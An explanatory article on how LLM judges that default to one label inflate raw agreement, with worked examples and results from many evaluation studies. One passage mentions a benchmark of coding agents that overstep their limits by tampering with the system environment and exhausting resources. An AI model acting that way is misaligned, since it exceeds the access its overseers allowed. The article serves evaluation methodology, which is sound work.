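# Label over-centralisation in LLM evaluators: how a judge that defaults to one category distorts agreement scores, and how to penalise it

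## LLM judges, label distributions and the problem of a default label

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from text to produce text. An LLM judge is an LLM used to label, score or compare the outputs of AI systems. It receives one or two texts and an instruction about what to decide, and it returns a label from a small fixed set. Before such judges existed, researchers had to choose between human experts, who are slow and expensive, and automatic metrics that count overlapping words. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that these metrics are cheap but miss much of what makes a story or an explanation good. An LLM judge is meant to be as sensitive to quality as an expert, at a cost close to that of the metrics, and people usually trust it because its labels agree with human ones.

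An over-centralised judge gives one label to far more items than warrant it, so its labels carry little information about the items. In the extreme case, a constant judge gives every item the same label. The failure is easy to miss when the judge's default label is also the most common human label, because the judge then agrees with people most of the time without distinguishing between items. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes safety judges that kept repeating the dominant label "safe" and so agreed with one another far more often than their reliability justified.

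### The labels a judge can give

The simplest judges choose between two labels. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had judges label each reply in a trivia quiz "correct" or "incorrect". Rubric-based evaluation also uses two labels, but it splits quality into separate criteria and the judge marks each one as met or unmet.

Other designs use more labels. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design, has a three-label version in which the judge distinguishes criteria that a response contradicts from those it merely fails to satisfy. *Architecture Matters* (2026), a study of question-answering systems whose document collections an attacker has poisoned, uses seven labels, including "confident and correct", "uncertain but correct" and "hedging".

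In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. Many designs also allow a tie, and Gu and colleagues describe a four-option version that splits ties into "both good" and "both bad". Judges differ in how often they choose a tie, so *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in LLM responses, reports tie rates for its eight judges as context for their agreement scores.

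Judges may also use a rating scale, often from 1 to 5. In Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang's *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how judges react to rewording, the judge rates a summary's coherence this way. Scale labels are ordered, so giving a 4 instead of a 5 is a smaller mistake than giving a 1. A judge can default to one label in any of these formats, whether it is "safe", "met", "tie", "A" or 4.

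### Checking a judge against reference labels

To validate a judge, researchers collect human or otherwise trusted labels, called reference labels, for a sample of items and compare them with the judge's labels for the same items. Thakur and colleagues first checked that people agreed among themselves. Three human judges matched their own majority vote 98.5% of the time, so one person per item was enough after that. Where people agree less, researchers compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. In *SLR-Eval*, two reviewers labelled the same 852 criteria and agreed on 89.6% of them, while a single LLM judgement agreed with a reviewer on 89.9% on average.

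Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, cite a recent analysis of papers on text generation, which found that fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

The reference labels may also be unreliable. For their own test of 600 question-answer pairs, Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the majority verdict of 60 judge designs wherever at least 90% of the designs agreed, which covered 553 items, and resolved the other 47 by hand. This reduced manual labelling, and each judge had the verified answer, but a default shared by nearly all the judges would have passed into the reference labels. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) notes that researchers who pool several human ratings into one label assume that each item has a single true rating.

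A confusion matrix sets out the comparison. It is a table that counts items by reference label (the rows) and judge label (the columns), and it treats the reference label as right. Four quantities come directly from it:

- Prevalence is the share of items that carry a given label in the reference labels: a row total divided by the number of items.
- Judge label rate is the share of items to which the judge gives a given label: a column total divided by the number of items.
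- Recall of a label is the share of the items truly carrying that label to which the judge gives it: the matching cell divided by its row total.
- Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two labels are the same: the sum of the diagonal cells divided by the number of items. Papers also call it accuracy, exact match or percent agreement.

Raw agreement is the easiest figure for readers to understand, but it can be high even when recall on some labels is very poor. The seven-label judge in *Architecture Matters* agreed with human labels on 86.5% of 384 responses. People had labelled 210 of those "confident and correct", and the judge found 90% of them. Only 13 were labelled "uncertain but correct", and the judge found two.

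### Three judges and 100 responses

Suppose people have labelled 100 chatbot responses, 90 as safe and 10 as unsafe. Three LLM judges label the same responses. Judge A labels them all safe. Judge B labels two unsafe and is right about one. Judge C labels 20 unsafe and is right about eight.

| Reference label | A: safe | A: unsafe | B: safe | B: unsafe | C: safe | C: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
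| Safe (90) | 90 | 0 | 89 | 1 | 78 | 12 |
| Unsafe (10) | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge label rate of "safe" | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Recall of "safe" | 100% | 98.9% | 86.7% |
| Recall of "unsafe" | 0% | 10% | 80% |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | 86% |

Raw agreement ranks A and B joint first and C last, which is the wrong order for anyone who wants to find unsafe responses. Before any judge has run, a response has a 10% chance of being unsafe. That chance is still 10% after Judge A calls the response safe. It drops to 9 in 98, or about 9.2%, if Judge B calls it safe, which hardly justifies running the judge. If Judge C calls it safe, the chance drops to 2 in 80, or 2.5%.

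Twelve of Judge C's 20 flags are false alarms, but a human reviewer who read those 20 responses would find eight of the ten unsafe ones. Judge A gives the reviewer no guidance about which responses to read. Raw agreement penalises a false alarm and a miss equally, and since safe responses outnumber unsafe ones nine to one, C has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch an unsafe response.

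A judge that always gives the same label can score well if that label is common in the reference data. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, give the example of a predictor that always answers "no" and scores 0.90 when 10% of the true answers are "yes". An early version of JudgeSense accidentally put the better response first in every comparison, so a judge that always picked "A" looked perfect. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version. The rebuilt benchmark shows each pair in both orders, which makes "A" correct half the time and lowers the same judge's score to 50%.

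A high agreement score doesn't show whether a judge answers "safe" by default or because the items are safe. Coefficients such as Cohen's kappa are one attempt to distinguish these cases, by discounting the agreement expected by chance.

### Correct skew

A judge can give most items the same label and still be correct. A perfect judge would call 90 of these 100 responses safe, and an observer who saw only its output might well suspect a default. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a benchmark of Bengali social media posts, LLM annotators answered "No" to the question about hateful content for 95.4% of the samples. On its own, that figure is consistent with both a default to "No" and a collection in which hateful posts are rare.

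Comparing a judge's label rate with prevalence is of limited help. Judge B's rate for "safe" is 8 points above the true 90%, and Judge C's is 10 points below it, so the comparison slightly favours Judge B, which is nearly useless. A judge could even match prevalence exactly without being able to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. If it flagged ten responses at random, it would catch one unsafe response on average, and its expected raw agreement would be 82%.

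This is why the definition of over-centralisation requires both that too many items fall under one label and that the labels carry little information. The random flagger is useless as a judge, but it meets only the second condition because it has no default label.

### Leniency

Leniency is a tendency to choose the favourable label. The term comes from research on human ratings, where it dates from 1929 and first described raters whose scores were well above the midpoint of the scale. In *Rating the Ratings*, a review of that research, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) object that a high average may be deserved, because employers select and train people to perform above the midpoint. More careful definitions compare the rating with what the performance warrants, which for an LLM judge is given by the reference label.

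A judge can favour one label without always choosing it. In Thakur and colleagues' model, a judge gives the right verdict with some probability and labels the remaining answers "correct" with a second probability, the leniency bias. For Llama-3 70B, one of the best judges in the study, the estimates were 0.87 and 0.90. This bias is strong but applies only to the 13% of cases that the judge does not otherwise get right, so under this model the judge would accept about 12% of wrong answers. Llama-2 70B, at 0.66 and 0.99, would accept about 34%. A judge that always answers "correct" would have values of 0 and 1.

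Vaugrante and Hagendorff measure leniency differently, as the share of a judge's errors that wrongly accept a response. Their judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, yet switching models could change leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. The measure shows the direction of a judge's errors but not how many there are. Judge A scores 100% because all ten of its errors pass an unsafe response. An excellent judge that made only one mistake in 100 would also score 100% if that mistake was to pass an unsafe response.

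In practice, no clear line separates leniency from over-centralisation. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested a judge of answers to questions about videos. When most of the worked examples in its prompt had "Yes" verdicts, the judge accepted 86% of 200 answers, while the human consensus accepted 56.5%. It made 66 false accepts and 7 false rejects. By those counts, it was right about 21 of the 28 answers it rejected, so its rejections were still informative. But it rejected only 21 of the 87 answers that the human consensus rejected, a recall of about 24%. This judge is lenient and well on the way to over-centralisation.

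An over-centralised judge can also be severe, if it marks nearly everything "incorrect", or neutral, if it answers "tie" to nearly every comparison.

### Central tendency

The term "over-centralisation" is easily confused with central tendency, the habit of rating near the middle of a scale and avoiding its ends. Saal and colleagues distinguish central tendency from restriction of range, in which ratings cluster around any point on the scale. Over-centralisation is much closer to restriction of range, because the judge can favour any label, and a set of two labels has no middle. Judges can also favour a point away from the middle when the labels do form a scale. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found a judge that preferred the score 4, and in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023) the judge gave most items a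 2, the top mark on a three-point scale.

Central tendency can also leave much of a judge's information intact. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, asked LLMs to score 597 drawings of a clock face, a screening test for cognitive impairment, from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). The set held about 100 drawings at each score. GPT-5 moved 57 of the 97 true 0s up to 1 and 60 of the 100 true 5s down to 4. These errors are serious because clinicians most need accurate scores at the ends of the scale. The headline figure, 92% of scores within one point of the reference, doesn't reveal them because each is only one point off.

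Still, GPT-5 mostly separated the bad drawings from the good ones. When Zhang and colleagues split the scale at 3 to separate impaired from intact, it identified 88% of the impaired drawings and 81% of the intact ones. A judge that gave every drawing a 4 would not separate them at all. Its raw agreement would be about 17% on this evenly balanced set, which would be easy to notice, but 90% on a set where nine in ten drawings deserved a 4.

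## Where LLM judges have been found to default to one label

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough measurement of a default to one label. It asked 14 LLMs to comment on the mistakes in 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. The same 14 models then judged all the comments, including their own. The prompt required each judge to list the student's mistakes, compare the student's code with a corrected version and write a short analysis before labelling a comment "valid" or "invalid".

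Human experts labelled the 5,973 comments from six of the 14 models. They found 453 (7.6%) invalid because the advice was wrong or referred to code the student had not written. The other 5,520 were valid, though some were superfluous.

Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid comments but fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. All 14 judges accepted 58% of the valid comments, whereas only 2% of the invalid comments drew a rejection from all 14. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past every judge. (Jain and colleagues give the share as 26% in one place and 29% in another.)

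A judge with recalls of exactly 96% on valid comments and 25% on invalid ones would agree with the experts on about 91% of the comments, slightly less than the 92% that a constant judge would score by calling everything valid. Its rejections would still be useful, because about a third of the comments it rejected would be truly invalid, compared with 7.6% of all comments. Its acceptances would be much less informative, since 6.0% of the comments it accepted would also be invalid.

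This judge would label 94.4% of the comments valid, only two percentage points above the true rate. The excess looks small because so few comments were invalid. Even a judge that labelled every comment valid would exceed the true rate by only 7.6 points.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recall of invalid comments, at 53.5%, but the lowest recall of valid comments, at 83.8%, which puts its raw agreement near 82%. Anyone choosing a judge by raw agreement would pass it over, even though it caught the most invalid comments. Popularity is a poor guide too, because some models that rank high in head-to-head user votes had poor recall of invalid comments.

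### Correcting the feedback judges

Jain and colleagues wanted the judges to estimate what share of a model's feedback is valid, so that developers could assess a new model without paying for human labels. By the experts' count, the true share ranged from 86.5% for GPT-4 to 95.4% for Claude Opus 3. Judges mostly estimated too high, but the largest error was an underestimate of 17.6 points, from a judge that put Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2% when the true figure was 92.8%. A judge that always answered "valid" would have had a smaller maximum error, 13.5 points on GPT-4.

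| Method | Largest error in a model's estimated share of valid feedback (points) |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8 |
| Majority vote after data repair | 4.8 |
| Veto by any four judges, after data repair | 2.8 |
| Regression with no human-labelled models | 15.8 |
| Regression with five human-labelled models | 1.2 |

The majority vote did badly at first because 9.7% of the labels were missing. Judges had misquoted the comment or broken the output format, and a comment with too many missing votes could not reach the eight "valid" votes it needed. Recovering labels with approximate text matching cut the missing share to 3.5% and the error to 4.8 points, but the majority still caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments.

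Because the judges tend not to reject comments, the minority veto counts a comment as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges label it invalid. This rule kept recall of valid comments at 95.5% and raised recall of invalid ones to 30.9%. It also worked well when some labels were missing. However, finding the threshold of four required human labels.

At those recalls, the veto would wrongly reject about 248 valid comments and wrongly accept about 313 invalid ones, or 69% of all the invalid comments. Its error in the estimated share is small because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel in the total.

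The regression models the judges' errors directly. Let *g* be the true share of valid comments from one model, *s* a judge's recall of "valid" and *t* its recall of "invalid". The share of that model's comments that the judge calls valid should then be

*g* × *s* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *t*).

The first term covers valid comments the judge accepts, and the second covers invalid comments it accepts by mistake. With 14 models and 14 judges, we have 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns (one *g* for each model, and an *s* and a *t* for each judge).

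The observed shares alone cannot determine the unknowns. If a judge calls 95% of a model's comments valid, it could be that 95% are valid and the judge is perfect, or that 90% are valid and the judge accepts half of the bad ones. Human labels for some models rule out one of these explanations. The fitting procedure therefore penalises solutions that differ from the human-labelled values, and Jain and colleagues got the best results when they weighted errors in *t* ten times as heavily as errors in *s*.

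With human labels for one model, the method matched the best voting rule, and with five its error fell to 1.2 points. This comparison slightly favours the method, because 1.2 is an average over six tests, each on the one labelled model left out of fitting, while the figures for voting are the worst of six. But with four or more labelled models, the method beat the best voting rule whichever models were chosen. The method assumes that a judge's recalls stay the same from one model's feedback to another's. It also corrects only the total, so it can't show a teacher which comments are wrong.

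### Safety judges

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* compares how LLM judges behave on two kinds of content. GPT-4o-mini answered 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 requests involving violence and other overt harms. Google Translate translated each exchange into five more languages. Six LLM judges then answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe.

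The study had no human reference labels, so it measures consistency using Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance. The table shows how consistently each judge answered the safety question about the advice responses when only the language changed.

| Judge | Same label across languages | Alpha |
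|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | undefined |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8% | 0.29 |
| Command A | 98.7% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 |

Haiku changed its label most often and had the highest alpha. GPT-4o-mini, which had also written the responses, gave every response the same label in every language, so its alpha is undefined. It did not do this elsewhere. Its safety labels varied slightly when the advice was paraphrased, and its alpha on the violence set was 0.50.

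On the advice responses, the six judges gave matching safety labels 74% to 79% of the time, depending on the language, but alpha was between −0.04 and −0.01. On the violence set, their labels matched about 90% of the time, with alpha between 0.42 and 0.61.

Much of the disagreement over advice comes from Haiku, which labelled most of those responses unsafe. The other five judges matched one another on about 93% of labels, mostly "safe". The prompt lists advice in regulated domains as an example of unsafe content, so Haiku was arguably the judge that followed the instructions. In one case, GPT-4o-mini had predicted a loan applicant's credit score in a single sentence with no disclaimer. Gemini labelled the English version safe and the Hindi translation unsafe, and a human annotator agreed with the unsafe label. The number of wrong "safe" labels is unknown because there are no reference labels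 for the whole set.

*UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark of human-rights violations in LLM responses, does have human labels. Three of its four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant responses. Fanar was the most lopsided, with about 14 misses per false alarm under one prompt and 20 under another. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the ratio to about five to one. ChatGPT had more false alarms than misses. These ratios show the direction of the errors but not the recall. Fanar's safety filter also blocked it from judging many of the violating responses, so the counts omit some of the most important cases.

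A judge can have a Cohen's kappa near zero without defaulting to one label. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on improper file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 on tampering with the system environment and exhausting its resources. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes the low values to the rarity of those two violations. With so few violations, a kappa just below zero usually means that the judge and the annotators flagged no case in common. Either a judge that defaults to "no violation" or a decent judge that happened to get a handful of cases wrong would produce this result.

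### Judges that crowd part of a scale

The set of clock drawings described earlier was balanced, so no score was common enough for a judge to benefit from defaulting to it. GPT-5's scores still clustered towards the middle. It gave the correct 0 to only 35% of the worst drawings and the correct 5 to only 22% of the best.

GPT-5 seems to have been hardly able to tell drawings that deserved a 5, the top score, from drawings that deserved a 4. It gave a 5 to 22 of the true 5s and 26 of the true 4s. A judge that could see the difference but disliked extremes would still give more 5s to the true 5s. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that GPT-5 can recognise a top drawing but holds back from the top score. They cite the 26 true 4s that received a 5 as evidence that it was willing to use that score.

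The other models crowded more. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to three of the 100 drawings that deserved one. The effect is plainer when scores of 3 or below count as impaired and higher scores as intact:

| Judge | Average error (points) | Recall of "impaired" | Recall of "intact" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 97% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 99% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 96% | 31% |

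At that cutoff, Gemini labelled about 90% of the drawings impaired, when two-thirds were. Because Gemini tended to avoid high scores, splitting the scale in two made "impaired" its default label.

Image models that Zhang and colleagues trained on clock drawings did not show this pattern. The best of them had an average error of 0.52 points, and 25.6% of its scores erred toward the middle, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5's scores crowded in the same way on a second set of 386 drawings from Thailand.

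Adding 30 scored drawings to the prompt as examples, five for each score, raised GPT-5's accuracy on the true 5s from 22% to 52%. Accuracy on the true 0s, which come from the patients a screening test most needs to find, rose only from 35% to 41%. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether medical language was making the model cautious by removing it and presenting the task as a check of image quality. Accuracy on the true 5s fell to 5%, and the average error rose to 0.82.

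Crowding into one label can depend on what the scale measures. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), LLMs scored texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on several numerical scales. For political leaning, they put 44% to 67% of the texts in the middle category, compared with 19% in the human labels. This means they put at least a quarter of all the texts in the middle when the human label was different. For sentiment, the models used the middle category slightly less than people did. For toxicity, they put 8% to 52% of the texts in the high category, depending on the numerical scale, compared with 43% in the human labels.

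When a judge rates answer quality without a reference answer, its scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found this on both 5-point and 10-point scales, with frequent ties. The paper's explanation is that most responses look strong in isolation. The ratings were also unstable, with at least one in five differing from the score that the same judge most often gave the same response.

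### An early case: GPT-4 in nine languages

LLM judges have shown a preference for top marks almost since they were first used. In *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, GPT-4 scored about 7,400 texts that a GPT-4 writing application had produced in nine languages. Three people also scored each text, giving more than 20,000 human judgements. Three of the criteria were scored from 0 to 2: how natural the language sounded, how good the content was and how well the text followed instructions.

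GPT-4 kept giving its usual score of 2, even where people disagreed or gave lower scores. In Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, the annotators disagreed about 26% of the texts, and GPT-4 almost never gave any of those a 0 or a 1. This suggests that GPT-4 defaults to 2, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because 2 could still be the majority score for a text the annotators disagreed about, such as when two gave it a 2 and the third gave it a 1.

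In a more telling test, the researchers shuffled 10% of the words and had GPT-4 rate again how natural the language sounded. For Chinese and Japanese texts written from a short prompt, the score never dropped. Flexible word order in those languages may explain part of this, as the researchers point out, but a judge that assessed the texts closely should have marked down at least some of them.

Agreement scores were high throughout. For offensive content, agreement between GPT-4 and the annotators reached 1.00, but no text in the data was rated offensive, so a judge that always answered "none" would have done equally well. More detailed instructions made GPT-4 slightly more likely to give low scores, and its agreement with people fell slightly. Examples in the prompt made no clear difference to agreement. The researchers concede that people rated most of the texts highly, so the high agreement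 could mean either that GPT-4 judged well or that it tended to give high scores.

### Twenty-five judges without a collapse

Bellibatlu and colleagues provide the best evidence against a general tendency to default to one label. A judge that always answered "yes" would pass their rewording test perfectly, because its verdict would never change. A reviewer pointed this out, so the researchers checked how widely each of their 25 judges spread its answers over the labels.

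They used entropy, which is 0 bits when a judge always gives the same answer, 1 bit when it divides its answers evenly between two labels, and 2.32 bits when it divides them evenly among five.

| Task | Labels | Lowest entropy of any judge | Median | Even use of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a statement factually correct? | yes, no | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| How coherent is a summary? | 1 to 5 | 1.031 | 1.751 | 2.322 |
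| Which passage is more relevant? | A, B | 0.981 | 1.052 | 1.000 |
| Which response is better? | A, B | 0.881 | 1.018 | 1.000 |

Magistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral, had the lowest value, 0.881 bits, which corresponds to a 70:30 split. It must have favoured "B", because no judge answered "A" more than 60% of the time. Since "B" is right only half the time, Magistral Small leaned noticeably towards the second response, but it was far from giving the same answer every time. On the factual statements, no judge that gave only the two permitted answers can have used either one for more than about 64% of its verdicts.

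Some entropy values in the table exceed the supposed maximum because refusals and unreadable answers count as extra outcomes, so a judge that often fails to answer looks more varied than its labels are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "A" in only 4.5% of its response comparisons, yet its entropy stayed above the minimum. On that task, 43% of its output was unreadable.

An entropy near 1 bit is also hard to interpret on the five-point coherence scale. An even split between two scores gives 1.00, but giving 80% of summaries the same score and dividing the rest equally among three others gives 1.04. The lowest coherence figure could therefore come from a judge with a strong default. Judges were also least accurate on coherence. The best judge matched the human score 45.2% of the time, compared with 34.8% for always answering 4.

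### Why the findings differ

The two largest comparisons of judges, with 14 and 25 models, seem to contradict each other, and differences in label prevalence don't fully explain why. Valid comments made up 92% of the programming feedback, while Bellibatlu and colleagues balanced their labels on three of four tasks. But even on a balanced feedback set, a judge with 96% recall on valid comments and 25% on invalid ones would call about 86% of comments valid. The entropy of its labels would be 0.60 bits, far below any value in the table above. The high share of valid comments raised the feedback judges' raw agreement, but it does not account for their low recall on invalid comments.

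The choice of model doesn't explain the gap either. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a judge in both studies and in the safety study. The best score on invalid feedback was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 53.5%, so Flash recognised at most that share, yet it divided its verdicts on factual statements fairly evenly. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did not default to one label on the balanced tasks. Newer models are not reliably better. On the clock drawings, GPT-5.4 recognised far fewer intact drawings than GPT-5. However, the newest feedback judges date from 2025, so current models may well do better on that task than Jain and colleagues found.

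The label set matters more. Scales have middle or upper scores that a judge can give when in doubt. A choice between A and B has no equivalent, because neither letter means "acceptable". Half of the tasks in JudgeSense are choices of this kind, so they are poorly suited to detecting a judge that would call nearly everything safe. However, its factual statements and the programming feedback were both judged with two labels, one of them clearly favourable, and only the feedback judges defaulted to one label.

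Of the possible explanations, the task fits the evidence best. Judges default to one label when the less common label depends on noticing something subtle or absent, such as a wrong diagnosis of a bug or a missing disclaimer. They do so less when the evidence is obvious, as with violent content or the sentiment of a text. The safety study found the same pattern in Gemini's verdicts, with Gemini better at recognising appropriate content than at spotting omissions. Bad programming feedback may be especially hard to catch because an LLM wrote it and it probably looks plausible to other LLMs, which would explain why so much of it got past all 14 judges. None of these studies tested the idea properly, which would require giving the same judges easy and hard errors under the same labels and at the same prevalence.

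## How a default label produces high raw agreement

Raw agreement is an average of the judge's recalls, in which each label counts in proportion to its prevalence. With two labels of prevalence *p* and 1 − *p*, and recalls *s* and *t*,

raw agreement = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *t*.

A constant judge has a recall of 1 on its default label and 0 on every other label, so its raw agreement equals the default label's prevalence. This is how Judge A reached 90% earlier. If *k* labels are equally common, any constant judge scores 1/*k*, which is 50% for two labels and 20% for five. The balance of labels in the test set therefore determines whether raw agreement reveals the failure. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on how to choose LLM judges, notes that heavily unbalanced reference sets are common in safety evaluation.

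No judge that ignores the items has higher expected raw agreement than one that always gives the most common label. If a judge assigns labels at random, its expected raw agreement is the average of the labels' prevalences, weighted by how often it uses each label, and this average can't exceed the highest prevalence. Tuning a weak judge for raw agreement may therefore push it towards a default label.

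Even an informative judge can score lower than the constant judge. With two labels, a judge scores higher than the constant judge only if more than half of its non-default labels are right. Only eight of Judge C's 20 "unsafe" labels were right, so it scored below Judge A.

### A near-constant judge on real data

In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), 16 models summarised 100 news articles, and experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), six LLMs scored the same summaries. The experts' majority score for consistency was 5 on 89% of the summaries, so a judge that always answered 5 would have a raw agreement of 0.89 with the majority.

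One of the six LLMs, the small open model Mistral-v3, came close to doing this by giving a 5 to 97% of the summaries. The experts' majority was 5 on 89%, so Mistral must have matched it on at least 86%. GPT-4o gave a 5 to only 34% and a 4 to 44%, although the experts' majority was almost never 4, so its raw agreement can't have been higher than about 44%. Yet GPT-4o's scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.10 for Mistral's.

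GPT-4o's low agreement is a fault if the scores themselves matter, because it marked down most of the summaries that the experts considered fully consistent. But GPT-4o is the better judge for finding inconsistent summaries, even though its raw agreement is at least 42 points lower. Mistral even passed the test that Calderon and colleagues designed to decide whether an LLM can replace a human annotator. They also proposed a reweighted version of the test for unbalanced labels.

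The same habit produces low raw agreement on another criterion, relevance. Mistral gave 95% of the summaries a 5, but only 22% of the experts' scores were 5, so its raw agreement was at most about 27%.

### Counting near misses as agreement

Researchers sometimes count a judge's score as right if it is within one point of the reference. This is sensible when small misses matter little, but it also gives a constant judge credit for the labels on either side of its default. A judge that always answers 3 on a five-point scale is counted as right on every item that people rated 2, 3 or 4. If all five scores are equally common, its agreement rises from 20% with exact matching to 60%.

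The experts' scores in *SummEval* show how large the effect can be:

| Criterion | Always 5, exact | Always 4, exact | Always 4, within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 25% | 20% | 81% |
| Consistency | 89% | 0% | 91% |
| Fluency | 88% | 2% | 98% |
| Relevance | 22% | 44% | 93% |

Across the four criteria, a judge that always answered 4 would be exactly right about 17% of the time and within one point about 91% of the time. On the consistency criterion, it would be within one point more often than a judge that always answered 5, even though it would match the experts' majority on at most a handful of summaries.

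In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge scoring on five levels matched the human label on 66.7% of 135 examples and came within one level on 98.5%. The paper argues that exact agreement understates how good the judge is. The 98.5% is weak evidence for this, because always answering 4 would come within one level about as often on fluency in *SummEval*. The judge's score of 0.84 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large misses more than small ones is better evidence. It is within the range for pairs of human experts (0.74 to 0.90), whereas a constant judge would score 0.

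The tolerance can also be so wide that a constant judge can't fail. In *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026), a person checked a sample of GPT-5's correctness scores, using the labels "correct", "partially correct" and "incorrect". GPT-5 was within half a point of the manual label 87.5% of the time. The paper converts scores to labels with cut-offs at 0.25 and 0.75, which implies that the three labels stand for 1, 0.5 and 0. On that scale, a judge that always answered 0.5 would be within half a point every time. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the manual labels, so it was not giving a constant answer, but the 87.5% is not evidence that it judged accurately.

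Agreement within a tolerance is easier to interpret next to the best result a judge could get under the same rule by always giving the same score. On the clock drawings, where the six scores were about equally common, that baseline is about 50%. GPT-5's 92% agreement within one point is well above it.

### Leaving out ties and abstentions

Researchers often drop ties before they compute agreement. If the judge defaults to "tie", this removes the failure from the data and scores the judge only on the items where it chose another label.

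An early and influential example comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They compared LLM judges with about 3,000 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. Each judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and if its preference changed with the order, the researchers counted the verdict as a tie. They reported agreement with ties and without them:

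| Judge | Agreement, all votes | Votes left without ties | Agreement without ties | Agreed on a winner, share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 1,944 of 3,066 | 87% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 1,567 of 3,061 | 83% | 42% |
| Claude | 53% | 1,475 of 3,062 | 84% | 40% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Claude picked the same winner as the human voter in 40% of all comparisons, against GPT-4's 55%, though it appears nearly as good as GPT-4 when ties are excluded.

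The rise from 53% to 84% comes partly from having fewer labels to choose from, which raises the agreement expected from random guessing from 33% to 50%. The rest depends on which votes were removed. In a separate test with pairs of very similar answers, Claude favoured whichever answer came first 75% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-4. On the Arena votes, every such verdict counted as a tie, which the second calculation removed. A judge that always chose the first answer would have no votes left to score. Zheng and colleagues reported the number of remaining votes, so readers can see how many were removed.

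The practice is still common. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support by LLMs, reports pairwise agreement among three judges of 0.66, 0.71 and 0.76 with ties included, and 0.82, 0.86 and 0.91 on the comparisons where neither judge chose a tie. For the scores to rise that much, the second calculation must have dropped at least about 16% of each pair's comparisons.

Some judges may also answer "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 verdicts in which both the judge and the human sometimes abstain. Raw agreement is 71.4% if the researcher drops the 30 items with an abstention, 70.0% if abstentions count as "unmet", and 60.0% if they count as a separate label.

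The gap is much wider when the judge abstains by default. Suppose people can assess all 100 criteria, and the judge abstains on 80 and is right about 18 of the other 20. Agreement is 90% if the abstentions are dropped and 18% if they count as disagreements. Counting abstentions as "unmet" can also inflate agreement. If 90 of the 100 criteria are unmet, a judge that always abstains is scored as if it always answered "unmet", and its agreement is 90%.

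Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on LLM judges and found that the papers handled ties, refusals and abstentions in different ways and almost never explained the choice. They recommend reporting the score together with the share of items that remain after exclusions.

### Pooling criteria

Pooling the verdicts on all of a rubric's criteria into one confusion matrix can hide poor agreement on some of them. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with two criteria. Responses meet criterion A 80% of the time, and the judge's kappa on it is 0.9. Responses meet criterion B only 5% of the time, and the judge's kappa on it is 0.2. The average kappa is 0.55, but they put the kappa of the pooled verdicts at about 0.85. The pooled kappa is 0.89 if the judge uses "met" as often as people do on each criterion and the two criteria have the same number of items.

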